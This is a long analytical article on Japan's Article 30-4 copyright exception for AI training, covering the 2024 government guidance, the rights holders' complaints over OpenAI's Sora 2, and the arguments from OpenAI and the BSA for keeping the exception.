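# OpenAI and Japanese Copyright Law: Article 30-4 and the Dispute over Training Data

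## What Article 30-4 permits and how the 2024 guidance reads it

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use copyrighted works without the owner's permission, so long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Data analysis is one of the uses it lists, which makes the article the main legal basis in Japan for training generative AI. OpenAI trains its systems on very large collections of existing works, and the question is whether it may copy Japanese works for that purpose without permission.

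On the prevailing reading, Article 30-4 mostly permits copying works to train AI, provided that Japanese law governs the copying, which is a separate problem when the servers are abroad. The limits are narrow, experts disagree about some of them, and Japanese courts have hardly begun to rule. Much of the detail therefore comes from official guidance, 文化審議会's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), which English-language writers call the General Understanding. A subcommittee of the council that advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers the Copyright Act, published it on 15 March 2024.

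Japanese copyright law gives owners control over certain acts, such as reproducing a work or transmitting it to the public, but leaves everyone free to read, watch or remember a work. A computer cannot process a work without copying it, and *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) explains that this counts as reproduction even if the copy never leaves the company. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, sat on the drafting subcommittee and favours a broad exception, so the paper is an insider's account and is partisan in places. A developer may copy the same work when it collects and cleans the data, again when it feeds the data to the training program, and again when it trains a finished model further. Without an exception, it would need permission for all of these copies.

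### The wording

Article 30-4, in the English translation from Japan's Copyright Research and Information Center (CRIC, 2026), lets a person exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" in three listed cases, or in any other case where the aim is not for that person or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in the work. The listed cases are tests for developing recording technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which nobody perceives what the work expresses. The Act defines data analysis, the second item on its list, as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works or a large volume of data. A closing condition, the proviso, withdraws the exception where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

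The central term in Article 30-4 is "enjoy", a translation of the Japanese *kyōju*. The subcommittee began from its dictionary sense, which is to take in and savour something excellent or beneficial. On this reading, an act has an enjoyment purpose if it aims to satisfy somebody's intellectual or emotional wants through reading, watching or listening. Copyright owners earn their money from people with such wants, so a use that serves none of them normally doesn't reduce the owner's sales. Standard examples of uses without an enjoyment purpose include taking a computer program apart to see how it works and copying paintings to test a new printer. The assessment considers the manner of the use and the events leading up to it, as well as what the user claims to have intended.

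The necessity limit places little restriction on AI training. Because deep learning needs a great deal of data, the subcommittee concluded that volume alone does not exceed what is necessary. The proviso matters more, and the General Understanding applies it by considering whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or blocks a potential future sales channel, taking account of changes in technology.

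Lawyers at Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), describe how the burden would shift in a lawsuit. The owner proves the copying, the developer answers that it had no enjoyment purpose, and the owner may reply that the proviso applies. If the developer loses and no other exception applies, the owner can seek an injunction and, where the developer acted intentionally or negligently, damages. An order to destroy the trained model is much less likely. The subcommittee thought that a model is usually not a copy of the works it was trained on, though one that is highly likely to generate similar works might be.

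### How the exception became so broad

A 2009 amendment to Japan's Copyright Act added Article 47-7, which let people record and adapt works for computerised data analysis. Ueno counts it as the first exception of its kind in the world. The United Kingdom followed in 2014 and the European Union in 2019. Article 47-7 had one exclusion, for databases compiled for data analysts to use. That exclusion is no longer in the Act, but people still argue about it.

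In 2017 the advisory council considered and rejected a general clause like American fair use, which leaves courts to weigh each case. It instead recommended several rules, whose flexibility depended largely on how much a type of use might hurt copyright owners. The most flexible rule, now Article 30-4, was for uses that normally do no harm. For uses that do slight harm, the council proposed a tighter rule, now Article 47-5, which permits minor displays of a work alongside the results of a search or an analysis, such as the snippet under a search result. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. The subcommittee later pointed out that programs that generated content on a person's instruction already existed while officials were preparing the change. The complaints came afterwards, as their use spread.

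The exception is unusually permissive. A company may rely on it for a commercial product, and may even pass a dataset of other people's works to a third party. Owners cannot opt out. A developer does not need lawful access to the copy either, although one that knowingly collects from pirate sites runs a greater risk of liability for what its model later produces. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, by contrast, lets owners reserve their works from commercial data mining and requires lawful access. Ueno, who has urged Japan to make use of its rule since 2016, calls the country a "Paradise for Machine learning" but stresses that this applies to training and does not permit infringement through outputs.

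The Act also does not provide for any payment to the copyright owner. The subcommittee found a compensation scheme within copyright law hard to justify in theory, because analysis does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. That premise is easy to accept for a printer test, but much harder to accept for a system whose outputs may compete with the works it was trained on.

Many news outlets overstated the exception in 2023, according to Hugh Stephens in *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training*. They wrongly reported that Keiko Nagaoka, then the education minister, had told a Diet committee that Japan would not enforce copyright in AI training data. Stephens, a former Canadian diplomat and Time Warner executive who sympathizes with rights holders, regrets the lack of a lawful-access rule but reads the exception as careful and narrow. Ueno's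 broader reading fits the text better, because the conditions Stephens relies on do exist but don't restrict most large-scale training.

### The making of the guidance

By 2023 creators, developers and users of AI were asking the government what the law allowed. The Agency's copyright division wanted to address these concerns without waiting for court precedents to accumulate, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The subcommittee met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. Its thirteen members were eight legal academics, four practising lawyers and a judge of the Tokyo District Court, and they heard evidence from rights holders and AI businesses.

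文化庁's *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023), a progress report dated 11 December 2023, shows that the Agency was still asking when an enjoyment purpose can exist alongside analysis, and whether getting round a technical block on copying falls under the proviso. A public consultation from 23 January to 12 February 2024 then drew 24,938 comments, 73 of them from organisations.

The finished General Understanding is not binding, and the subcommittee stated this on the cover. Copyright law governs relations between private parties, so the courts interpret it, and the members declined to pass final judgement on any particular AI system. SOFTIC (2024) reported that the Agency described the document as refining how to read the existing Act. Officials were cautious about its status and, according to Ueno, suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title even at the last stage.

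A Japanese court could therefore disagree with any of the guidance, but there is little else to rely on. In September 2026, Chambers still treated it as the Agency's main interpretation and described the proviso as partly unsettled. Chambers expects some clarity from two pending lawsuits against the AI company Perplexity, one brought by the Yomiuri Shimbun group and the other by the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei.

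### When analysis and enjoyment coexist

Training a model is data analysis, which Article 30-4 lists as a non-enjoyment use. The subcommittee held that training can still fall outside the exception, because a single act can have more than one purpose, and the exception does not apply if any of them is enjoyment.

The enjoyment has to be of the work that the developer copies. Wanting to enjoy the new model's pictures is not an enjoyment purpose in this sense, but wanting the model to reproduce the copied works is. The clearest case in the General Understanding is further training of an existing model to make it reproduce all or part of the creative expression in the training data, for example by deliberately overfitting it (training it so hard on particular examples that it repeats them). Another is building a database for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents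 and answers from them, in order to output the creative expression in those documents.

Developers commonly take a finished model and train it a little more on a small set of works so that those works strongly influence its outputs. Whether Article 30-4 covers this depends on the developer's aim. The exception does not apply if the developer wants output in which a person can directly perceive the creative expression of those works, but it still applies if the aim falls short of that.

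Some lawyers reject this reasoning. Yasuyuki Echi, whose view Ueno reports, holds that because the Act lists data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, anything done for data analysis must qualify. Ueno usually favors a broad reading but finds the subcommittee's position understandable. The 2018 amendment dealt with data analysis in both Article 30-4 and Article 47-5, and only Article 47-5 allows minor output of the original work. It therefore makes sense to hold a developer who plans such output to that article's stricter conditions. This seems right, because on Echi's reading a developer could build a system to reproduce novels, call the process data analysis, and rely on the exception for the copying used to build it.

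A developer's purpose is hard to prove from outside, so a model's outputs matter as evidence, and the subcommittee's approach to them favours developers. If a model sometimes produces material that shares creative expression with a work it was trained on, that alone does not ordinarily show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose during training. If such overlaps occur "remarkably frequently", they may count as one factor pointing to such a purpose. Overlaps that arise because users set out to get copies do not count against the developer.

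The draft of 20 December 2023 did not include the word "remarkably", so merely frequent overlaps could have counted. Ueno objected on 2 January 2024 that businesses might then feel unable to rely on the exception unless they took measures to prevent frequent overlaps, and the word was added. The change made it harder to argue from outputs back to training, though nobody has set a numerical threshold.

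The subcommittee also found a mixed purpose where a user enters an existing work into a generative AI system to generate something similar. Its concrete examples for the development stage all involve further training or retrieval databases. They don't cover pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a developer such as OpenAI builds a general model from a vast body of data. The principle applies to pre-training too, but a copyright owner invoking it there would probably have to rely on how often the model produces similar output, or on internal evidence of what the developer intended.

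### Imitating one creator's style

Suppose a developer trains a model extensively on Studio Ghibli's films, and the model produces huge numbers of pictures that look like Ghibli's work without copying any frame or character. Customers who might have paid for Ghibli's work use these pictures instead. Does the proviso to Article 30-4 apply?

Most of the subcommittee thought that if outputs share only ideas with the originals, the creator's loss, even if real, is not a loss to the "interests of the copyright owner" under the Act. They reasoned that copyright protects expression, not ideas, and that a style is ordinarily an idea. A minority argued that the interests in the proviso need not be the same as the damage caused by infringement, so a model that displaces demand for a particular creator's work could fall within it. Echi and others outside the subcommittee similarly argue that training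 specialised to one creator's works could close off future sales of those works.

The wording of this passage caused intense debate. Ueno notes that it is the only place where the document records a minority view in the main text and not in a footnote, as the opinion of "a certain number" of members. Ueno sides with the majority, for three reasons:

- Copyright does not protect the interest that suffers, so the harm can scarcely count as unreasonable prejudice to a copyright owner.
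- Everyone agrees that the exception covers taking a program apart to study it. If someone then writes a rival program using the same unprotected algorithms, the first owner loses business, and the minority's logic would seem to bring the proviso into play there as well.
- The minority view could scare developers away from building specialised models.

The second of these arguments is the most persuasive, because it shows what the minority would have to accept in other cases. The text does give the minority some support, though. The subcommittee's own test for the proviso includes effects on potential sales channels, and a large number of imitations would clearly affect those.

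A handful of works by one creator may share creative expression as well as a style. Training a model to output that expression involves an enjoyment purpose, so the exception does not apply, regardless of the proviso. Even where copyright gives no remedy, the General Understanding leaves room for an ordinary tort claim against a person whose mass imitation wrongfully harms a creator's business or personal interests.

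Whether an output infringes is a separate question. The copyright owner must show that the output is similar to an existing work and that it depends on that work. Similarity means that one can directly perceive the work's essential expressive features in the output. If the model was trained on the work, the subcommittee would ordinarily presume dependence, even if the user had never heard of the work, unless technical safeguards ensure that the model cannot output the work's expression.

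### Scraping that copies an analysis database

One application of the proviso is undisputed. If a company sells an analysis database, meaning a database work organised for easy data analysis, nobody may copy it for analysis without paying, because analysts are its customers and free copying would destroy its market.

Scholars disagree about how much further the proviso reaches. Its wording is general, and some, including Echi, would apply it to other cases. Ueno would mostly confine it to analysis databases, the only exclusion in the old Article 47-7. The 2018 amendment was meant to widen the exception, and an upper-house committee resolved at the time that uses already permitted should remain so. On this argument, it would be strange for such a reform to prohibit copying that was lawful in 2017. The subcommittee did not choose between the two views.

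The General Understanding focuses on a harder case, in which a newspaper publishes articles on its website for people to read and also sells them as a machine-readable data feed for analysis. A developer scrapes the website instead of using the feed. The General Understanding accepts that the proviso may apply if the material the developer gathers amounts to a creative part of the database.

The subcommittee then extended this to databases not yet on sale. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to turn away the crawlers that gather training data. An owner's objection does not by itself trigger the proviso, because exceptions exist to allow use without consent, and treating every refusal as decisive would in effect create an opt-out. But if a site blocks AI crawlers and its owner has a record of building or licensing such databases, one may infer from the two together that the owner plans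 to sell one. A developer that gets round the block and scrapes the site in bulk may then be harming the future market for that database. The subcommittee's examples of publishers that combine blocks with licences include Axel Springer of Germany, which licenses its articles to OpenAI.

Some members doubted that bypassing a block necessarily harms the future market for a database, and some thought the proviso should not apply even if it did.

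Ueno accepts the principle but interprets it narrowly. The collection of articles must qualify as a database work, meaning that its contents were creatively selected or arranged, and it must be organised for analysis. An ordinary article archive with a data-mining licence would not qualify. The scraped material must also reproduce the creativity in the selection, which for a newspaper means the editors' choice of subjects. A developer that took articles from thousands of sites could argue that its dataset reflects no particular person's selection, but one that copied nearly all of a single newspaper's archive would be more open to a claim.

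Even where scraping falls under the proviso, it does so only "in relation to the relevant database work", a phrase added after repeated comments from Ueno, who pressed the point until the subcommittee's final meeting. The owner of the database can sue and, in Ueno's view, can ask a court to stop the scraping before it is complete, but the copyright in each individual article gives no such claim. Ueno therefore objects to a July 2024 checklist in which the Agency told rights holders that they can legally prevent unauthorised AI training by having their works sold as part of a training dataset. An illustrator who followed that advice still could not use the copyright in the illustrations to stop the training.

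## The rights holders' case for narrowing the exception

Japanese rights holders want to narrow the Article 30-4 exception. They argue that creators supply the material that generative AI learns from, receive nothing for it, and then have to compete with its output.

### Supplying the material, then competing with the output

The Japan Book Publishers Association, speaking also for magazine and digital publishers, made the argument most fully on 23 April 2026 to the Cabinet Office's expert panel on intellectual property and AI (minutes in 内閣官房, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）*, 2026). The association accepts that AI, like people, has to learn from earlier works. But it argues that a model doesn't have people's limits of time, stamina and memory, so each work it takes in adds to a huge pool of knowledge that can be used to produce new material in bulk. The association fears that if this material displaces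 the works the model learned from, those works will no longer bring in the income that new ones depend on, and the cycle of creation will break. It therefore wants developers to get licences for training and pay for them.

Newspapers describe a similar loss. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association worries in its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) that readers who are satisfied with an AI answer never visit the site that published the reporting, so publishers may have to report less. Individual creators have fewer defences. One commenter in a government consultation claimed that many had closed social media accounts or deleted posts to keep their work out of training.

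This challenges the premise that analysis does not normally harm copyright owners, but neither the publishers nor the newspapers gave the panel an estimate of their losses. The newspapers' example also comes mostly from services that look up and summarise articles, where Article 47-5 matters at least as much as Article 30-4.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade body for software companies, told the panel on 21 April that content from a single web address has very little effect on a model's output. According to the minutes (内閣官房, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）*, 2026), panel member Tamura agreed that single items have little effect but said that many items together can have a large one. If a developer trains a model on many pictures labelled "Doraemon", the cartoon cat, and the model then draws something like Doraemon, the result depends heavily on those pictures as a group. Tamura's point seems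 right, though it helps the owners of famous characters more than an illustrator with a small portfolio.

Rights holders make three demands in response to this grievance, and often conflate them. The first is a stricter reading of Article 30-4 as it stands, which a court or revised guidance could supply. The second is that developers should need permission to train on a work, or should at least have to respect its owner's refusal. The article requires neither, so the Diet would have to amend it. The third, which nearly all the rights holders make, is that developers disclose what they trained on. Disclosure would leave the scope of the exception unchanged but make it easier to catch developers who exceed it.

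### Sora 2 and the government's request

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video-generation model and app, on 30 September 2025. *Altman's AI fantasy meets legal reality* (2025), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that users were soon making clips based on real cartoons and games, from South Park to Pokémon. OpenAI ran the app on an opt-out basis, so it could use a character until the owner objected. Under an opt-in system, it would have needed the owner's agreement first.

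Japan's Cabinet Office reacted within a week, asking OpenAI on 6 October to take measures against infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request on 10 October, as Jiji Press reported in Adnkronos' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). On 12 October Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, went further on television, saying that the government had asked OpenAI to switch to opt-in and that rights holders needed a way to get paid when their characters appeared (The Japan Times, 2025). The government had also asked for a way for owners to have clips deleted, and Taira said OpenAI had complied.

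Comics Beat quoted Shiozaki, a member of the Diet, as suggesting that if things did not improve, the government could use the AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, to ask OpenAI about Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its record on deletions. Article 16 of the Act lets the government analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures.

As reported, the ministers' requests concerned characters appearing in the app. They did not ask OpenAI to get permission for training, which Article 30-4 does not normally require.

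On 31 October, the Association of Japanese Animations, the Japan Cartoonists Association and 17 companies, including Kodansha, Shogakukan and Kadokawa, issued *生成AI時代の創作と権利のあり方に関する共同声明* (2025). They wanted AI companies to obtain the necessary permission for both training and output, disclose their training data, and pay rights holders who agree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already hinted at a move to opt-in, but the signatories could not tell whether this was company policy.

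The signatories also argued that an opt-out system conflicts with the principles of Japanese copyright law and international copyright treaties. The argument is strong for clips that reproduce a protected character, because an owner's silence is not a licence. They applied the same principle to training without mentioning Article 30-4, and the argument is much weaker there.

### CODA's letter of 27 October 2025

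The best-known Japanese complaint came from the Content Overseas Distribution Association, or CODA, a trade body whose members include anime, manga and game companies. It dates from 2002, when two government bodies called for an organisation to promote Japanese content abroad and fight piracy. CODA (2025) wrote to OpenAI at its members' request and asked for two things:

- that OpenAI not use members' content for machine learning without permission in the operation of Sora 2;
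- that OpenAI respond sincerely to members' claims and inquiries about infringement connected with Sora 2's outputs.

The second request fits easily within existing law. The first depends on CODA's statement that in Japan "prior permission is generally required" to use a copyrighted work. This is a fair description of copyright in general, though the Japanese text, CODA's *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025), uses a phrase closer to "in principle" than to "generally". Under Article 30-4, however, data analysis does not require permission by default, so training requires it only where the exception does not apply.

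CODA argues from OpenAI's outputs that Article 30-4 does not cover the training. It found videos closely resembling Japanese works and concluded that OpenAI had trained on Japanese content. Such training would not by itself fall outside the exception, but CODA considers that where a system reproduces particular works, or generates something similar, the copying done during training "may constitute copyright infringement". CODA's letter doesn't include the reasoning for this, which is presumably that such outputs suggest the works were copied for people to enjoy, a purpose the exception does not cover.

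The English version of CODA's letter says that "a large portion" of what Sora 2 produces closely resembles Japanese content, while the Japanese version says only that Sora 2 has generated many such videos. The difference matters because, under the General Understanding, the frequency of overlaps may suggest an enjoyment purpose, and many clips could still be a small share of a popular app's output. CODA's announcement gives neither a count nor a percentage.

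CODA also told OpenAI that Japanese law does not let a company avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards. This is correct, and removing an infringing clip later does not undo the infringement. But if the exception covers OpenAI's training, an owner's objection would not ordinarily make that training unlawful.

When CODA appeared before the Cabinet Office's panel on 21 April 2026, it had already held repeated talks with OpenAI about Sora 2. It compared its dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing a Major League team, and expected that the developers would soon refuse even to play. It said foreign companies were interpreting Article 30-4 too broadly, and it wanted the government to make sure they understood that training is illegal when it has an enjoyment purpose alongside analysis.

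Asked for specifics, CODA described its tests of a generative AI system. Entering "Doraemon" produced nothing, but a reworded prompt produced the character repeatedly. CODA had raised the point about coexisting purposes with the company concerned and asked it to stop. It had also consulted Japanese lawyers, who doubted that American fair use would apply.

CODA reads the law here as the subcommittee does, so it needs to prove the developer's purpose but does not need an amendment. The Doraemon test suggests that the model could draw the character and that a filter on the name was easy to bypass. It is weaker evidence of the developer's purpose, because the testers were trying to make the model produce the character.

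### What newspapers and publishers asked for in April 2026

The panel was drafting what became the Principles Code, which the government published in August 2026. Under this non-binding code, the government asks generative AI providers to disclose how they train their models and protect intellectual property. A consultation on the draft had drawn 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. Most of the rights holders' demands that April were therefore suggestions for a voluntary code, even where they sounded like calls for new law.

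The newspaper association told the panel on 21 April that law, technology and contracts were all failing to protect its members. AI systems generate so much, so quickly, that publishers cannot keep up by suing over each infringement, and they struggle to collect evidence. The newspapers suing Perplexity filed suit in August 2025 only after laborious preparation, and the association said many other companies looked suspicious.

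Technical blocks have practical problems. A publisher can use robots.txt to block a specific crawler only if it knows the crawler's name, and the association says many companies conceal theirs. Some developers may buy data that others have collected. Some crawlers serve both ordinary search and generative AI, so a newspaper that blocks one may disappear from search results. In its 2025 statement, the association called for everyone who collects data, AI company or not, to disclose the names of their crawlers.

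The association's point about contracts is the most relevant to the exception. A developer that can collect articles without permission has little incentive to pay for them, and the association adds in its slides that newspapers have much less bargaining power than giant AI companies. The law is somewhat circular here, because the proviso best protects publishers that sell analysis databases or have a record of licensing them, but free copying weakens the market in which publishers would build that record.

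Ueno, who also sits on this panel, asked which services were ignoring the General Understanding. The association named retrieval services that display more of an article than Article 47-5 allows, and services that bypass robots.txt. It did not claim that ordinary pre-training breaks the law. Article 47-5 does support the association's case for reform, however, because under its regulations the allowance for minor displays does not apply where a site has prohibited collection by means such as robots.txt. Japan therefore already has an opt-out for search and retrieval, and extending one to training would be a smaller step than it might appear.

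The book, magazine and digital publishers went further in their slides for 23 April. They proposed that developers should generally get rights holders' agreement before training, especially for commercial AI, and pointed to the EU's opt-out. They wanted clear criteria for what infringes, to keep developers from stretching the exception, and wanted each company to state its own position. They asked for advanced filters against outputs that resemble existing works or famous characters, and for a contact point for complaints. They also wanted limits on tools for further training that make it easy to imitate a particular creator. They wanted the state to press foreign companies with many users to do all this too.

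As evidence that licensing can work, the publishers cited a March 2026 report by their British counterpart, the Publishers Association. The association describes an established market and expects the number of participating publishers to nearly double during 2026. But it has an interest in promoting licensing, and Britain's data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research. The report suggests that publishers can sell such licences, but not that developers would buy them in Japan under the present law. Japanese publishers were also not yet ready to sell them; the book publishers' association had only begun considering AI clauses for its model contract between authors and publishers.

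In slides for the same hearing, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association said developers must not train on works without permission if people may use the system's outputs for enjoyment. This would change the exception, though it sounds like an application of it, because it depends on how people use the outputs rather than on the developer's aim. Since people watch, read and listen to much of what generative AI makes, the demand would remove most of the exception for such systems.

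Disclosure drew objections even though it would not change the exception. ABEJA, speaking for 11 AI start-ups, argued that Article 30-4 already restricts copyright at the training stage, so a novel deserves no more protection there than ordinary measurement data. On this view, giving copyright owners special rights to information makes little sense. But the argument assumes that the exception applies, which may depend on facts that only the developer has.

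The dispute also reaches beyond OpenAI. Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 the book publishers' association wrote to Nippan Group Holdings, the parent of a major wholesaler, about bulk sales to Anthropic. A publishing source told Kyodo that the group admitted one of its companies had sold books to Anthropic for about a year from December 2024, but the group said it had not known they were for AI training.

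### Proposals to amend Article 30-4

No bill to amend Article 30-4 appears to have reached the Diet by late November 2026. The Diet revised the Copyright Act on 17 June, but News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music* describes a different reform, which gives performers and record companies a share of the fees for music played in places such as cafes. Sekiguchi (2026) reports in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* that the government's intellectual property plan for the year favoured a transparency code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

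A more recent bill would amend Japan's AI law, which is separate from its copyright law. The draft, which a government panel outlined on 27 November, would strengthen the state's authority over AI and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

Some opposition parties have called for changes to copyright law. According to 論点マップ, a machine-compiled guide to Japanese policy debates, the Communist Party said in 2024 that an amendment was plainly necessary, and the Democratic Party for the People said that one should be considered. The guide names no bill. When the government's panel approved the Principles Code in August 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), attacked it for having neither legal force nor penalties.

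The industry bodies have been more cautious. In December 2024 the newspaper association asked for a legal framework suited to generative AI, as The Star (2024) reported, and in June 2025 it urged the government and the Diet to act quickly. By April 2026 it was asking for prompt consideration of legislation if influential foreign companies ignored the code. CODA and the Recording Industry Association of Japan likewise preferred to try the code first. None of these bodies proposed new wording for Article 30-4 to the panel. Fukui, a panel member, thought a minimal change in the law could make the code far more effective, but did not say which law.

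## OpenAI's case for keeping the exception

OpenAI wants Japan to keep its broad copyright exception, mainly because it gives AI developers legal certainty. The company has made this case only briefly, as policy advice, and does not appear to have publicly argued that Article 30-4 covers its own training. Most of the detailed argument comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which lists OpenAI as a member but also speaks for Microsoft, Adobe and dozens of other companies.

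OpenAI made its four main public statements on Japan within six months. On 3 October 2025 Sam Altman promised changes to Sora 2. On 22 October the company published an economic plan for Japan that included advice on copyright. In early November it gave the press a short statement about CODA's letter, and in March 2026 it told CODA that it was closing Sora 2. Only the economic plan deals with copyright policy, while the other three statements concern Sora 2. None of the four contains a legal argument about Japanese law.

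### The Japan Economic Blueprint

The economic plan, OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025), is an 18-page document the company calls its Economic Blueprint. Most of it concerns the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and the data centres and electricity this will require. Copyright takes up a few sentences in a recommendation about attracting talent and companies from abroad.

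OpenAI calls Japan's copyright system for AI "stable and flexible" and expects it to ease overseas partners' worries about legal uncertainty. It proposes that Japan keep this approach and write more specific guidelines, based on the General Understanding, so that companies can better predict how the law applies. Japan would then promote the result internationally as a "Japan model" that balances innovation with protecting creators. On the release page, OpenAI also praises the country's flexible intellectual-property framework.

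OpenAI doesn't mention paying creators or letting them opt out, and it doesn't say what data it used to train its own models. Creator protection is supposed to be half of the balance, but the recommendation includes no specific measure to protect creators.

OpenAI partly concedes that the law is less predictable than it could be by asking for more specific guidelines. Rights holders also want clearer criteria, but different ones. For instance, a guideline that set a numerical threshold for "remarkably frequently" would make the law more certain for everyone, but might well be unfavorable to a developer.

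The Blueprint's economic figures give little support to the copyright recommendation. OpenAI cites one estimate that full use of AI could add a cumulative 140 trillion yen to Japan's GDP, another that generative AI alone could raise real GDP by 16.2%, and research finding that Japanese companies using AI are 8.8% more productive than those that don't. These figures all concern the use of AI, and none isolates the effect of the exception. A factory in Osaka can use a model trained in another country.

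### Legal certainty

The only reason OpenAI itself gives for Japan's approach is legal certainty. It had made a similar case at greater length in Britain, where the government was considering a data-mining exception with an opt-out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), dated 25 February, urged the government to avoid policy uncertainty. The company preferred a broad exception that, as Press Gazette reported, would need no permission from rights holders. It argued that countries compete for AI investment because technology crosses borders and laws don't. RightsTech's *OpenAI and Google don’t like UK’s ‘opt out’ AI training plans either* (2025) also quotes OpenAI's objection that the EU's rules had "created uncertainty about what opt-out methods are workable and valid". These arguments concern British and European law, but they explain the company's general preference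 better than the Blueprint does.

BSA has applied the same reasoning to Japan. In comments on the draft Principles Code, BSA (2026) said the legislature deliberately chose Article 30-4 to stop legal uncertainty from holding back AI. It argued that companies that obey the law reasonably expect not to face further demands, even voluntary ones. On 21 April 2026, BSA told the government's panel that developers would move to wherever the law is predictable. It said that if Japan damaged its current environment, training would increasingly centre on English and Chinese, and Japanese consumers would lose out. The minutes from 内閣官房 record no figures supporting this forecast.

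Some evidence suggests that developers respond to copyright law. Onward, a British think tank, argues that legal uncertainty in the UK has pushed training to the United States, Japan and Singapore, and notes that even London-based Stability AI says it trains entirely abroad. BILETA, an academic association for technology law, says that Japan and Singapore have adopted broad exceptions "with much success". But legal certainty can't be the whole explanation if developers also choose the United States, which relies on fair use. Computing power and investment probably matter at least as much.

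The bigger problem with the argument from certainty is that a rule can be predictable without being permissive. A law that required payment at a fixed rate would also be predictable. The argument therefore counts against vague reforms, and against sudden ones that penalise companies for relying on the present law, but not against a clear opt-out. BSA itself says that technology companies and copyright owners are in discussions at standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force about automated signals for refusing AI training. If they agree on one, OpenAI's complaint about the EU will be much weaker.

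### BSA's legal argument

BSA also makes a legal argument that OpenAI has not made in its own name. BSA says that training calculates statistical patterns across a whole dataset, that nobody consumes the works for what they express, and that the finished model stores the patterns rather than the works. It concludes that a model's inputs are legally irrelevant to infringement and that courts should look at outputs. When outputs resemble existing works, BSA attributes the resemblance to features that recur across the training data, such as well-known characters, rather than to any one work.

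Much of this fits the subcommittee's view that ordinary training has no enjoyment purpose, but the conclusion goes too far. Under the General Understanding, copying with a mixed purpose needs permission, whatever the model later produces. On 21 April, panel member Okumura raised another objection, that deciding whether an output infringes may require knowing what went into the model, because infringement depends partly on whether the output derives from the earlier work. BSA replied with its point about single web addresses and added that tracing an output back to one is impossible. That would be a good answer to a demand to trace a particular picture, but it does not make the training data as a whole irrelevant.

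In August 2026 BSA objected to a sentence in the revised draft code that told companies not to infringe intellectual property when using data, including for AI training. It feared that readers would mistake lawful training for infringement, and it wanted the code to cite Article 30-4 and confirm that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had not changed its interpretation. This worry seems overstated, because an instruction not to infringe does not prohibit anything that Article 30-4 permits, and the Agency's interpretation already leaves some training outside the exception.

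### Licensing billions of works

A developer could hardly ask permission for everything it copies from the web. OpenAI does not make this argument in the Blueprint, but BSA supplies the main fact behind it, that a large training collection may contain billions of separate items from a vast range of sources. BSA used this fact to argue against detailed disclosure, but it is a stronger argument against a general duty to get permission. Copyright arises automatically, so an old forum post can have an owner just as a novel does, and often nobody can find that owner. Under an opt-in law, developers would have to leave out most such material or break the law.

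This is a very good argument against opt-in for the entire web, but a much weaker one against the alternatives. Under opt-out, owners come forward themselves, so developers don't have to search for them. A collecting society could charge developers a fee and divide the money, as such bodies already do for music. Big publishers are also easy to find, as OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer shows. BSA cites commercial licensing talks as a way developers and rights holders already deal with each other. The best reply is probably that a fee spread over billions of works would give most creators very little. That casts doubt on how much a payment scheme would help creators, but it doesn't show that one is impractical.

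### Access for small developers

OpenAI's Blueprint says that anyone can take part in developing AI in Japan, and calls this a global advantage. It does not explain how copyright contributes to this. One possible argument is that requiring permission for training might protect OpenAI and Google from new Japanese competitors, because start-ups often can't pay for the lawyers and licences that large companies can.

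Japanese start-ups have made related complaints about the cost of disclosure. The group led by ABEJA objected that two of the draft code's three principles, those on individual requests for information about training data, had no equivalent in the EU's AI Act. Panel member Fukuda, who develops technology for games and animation, supported the code's aim of protecting rights holders but warned that excessive rules could discourage start-ups. Neither complaint was about narrowing Article 30-4, though a licensing duty would presumably cost small companies more than disclosure would.

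Japan could avoid this problem by keeping training free for small developers while asking the largest ones to pay. The Japan Intellectual Property Association told the panel that some EU disclosure duties depend on a model's computing scale, and Japan could use a similar threshold. Free data may also help the largest companies most, because only they can afford the computing power to train on so much of it. Access for small developers is therefore a poor reason to give OpenAI such a broad exception, though it is a decent reason to keep some exception.

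### Altman's reply on Sora 2

OpenAI's response to the Sora 2 complaints was about characters in videos, and it began before the Japanese government's request. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised two changes "soon", one of which would give rights holders finer control over the generation of their characters, including the option to forbid it altogether. He warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. He also praised "the remarkable creative output of Japan" and remarked on how strongly users felt about Japanese content.

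The second change was that OpenAI would try sharing part of the revenue from videos with rights holders who wanted users to generate their characters. Users were making far more videos than the company had expected, often for very small audiences, and it needed to earn money from them. Altman said the exact revenue-sharing model would take trial and error, and he hoped fans' attention would be worth more to rights holders than the payments.

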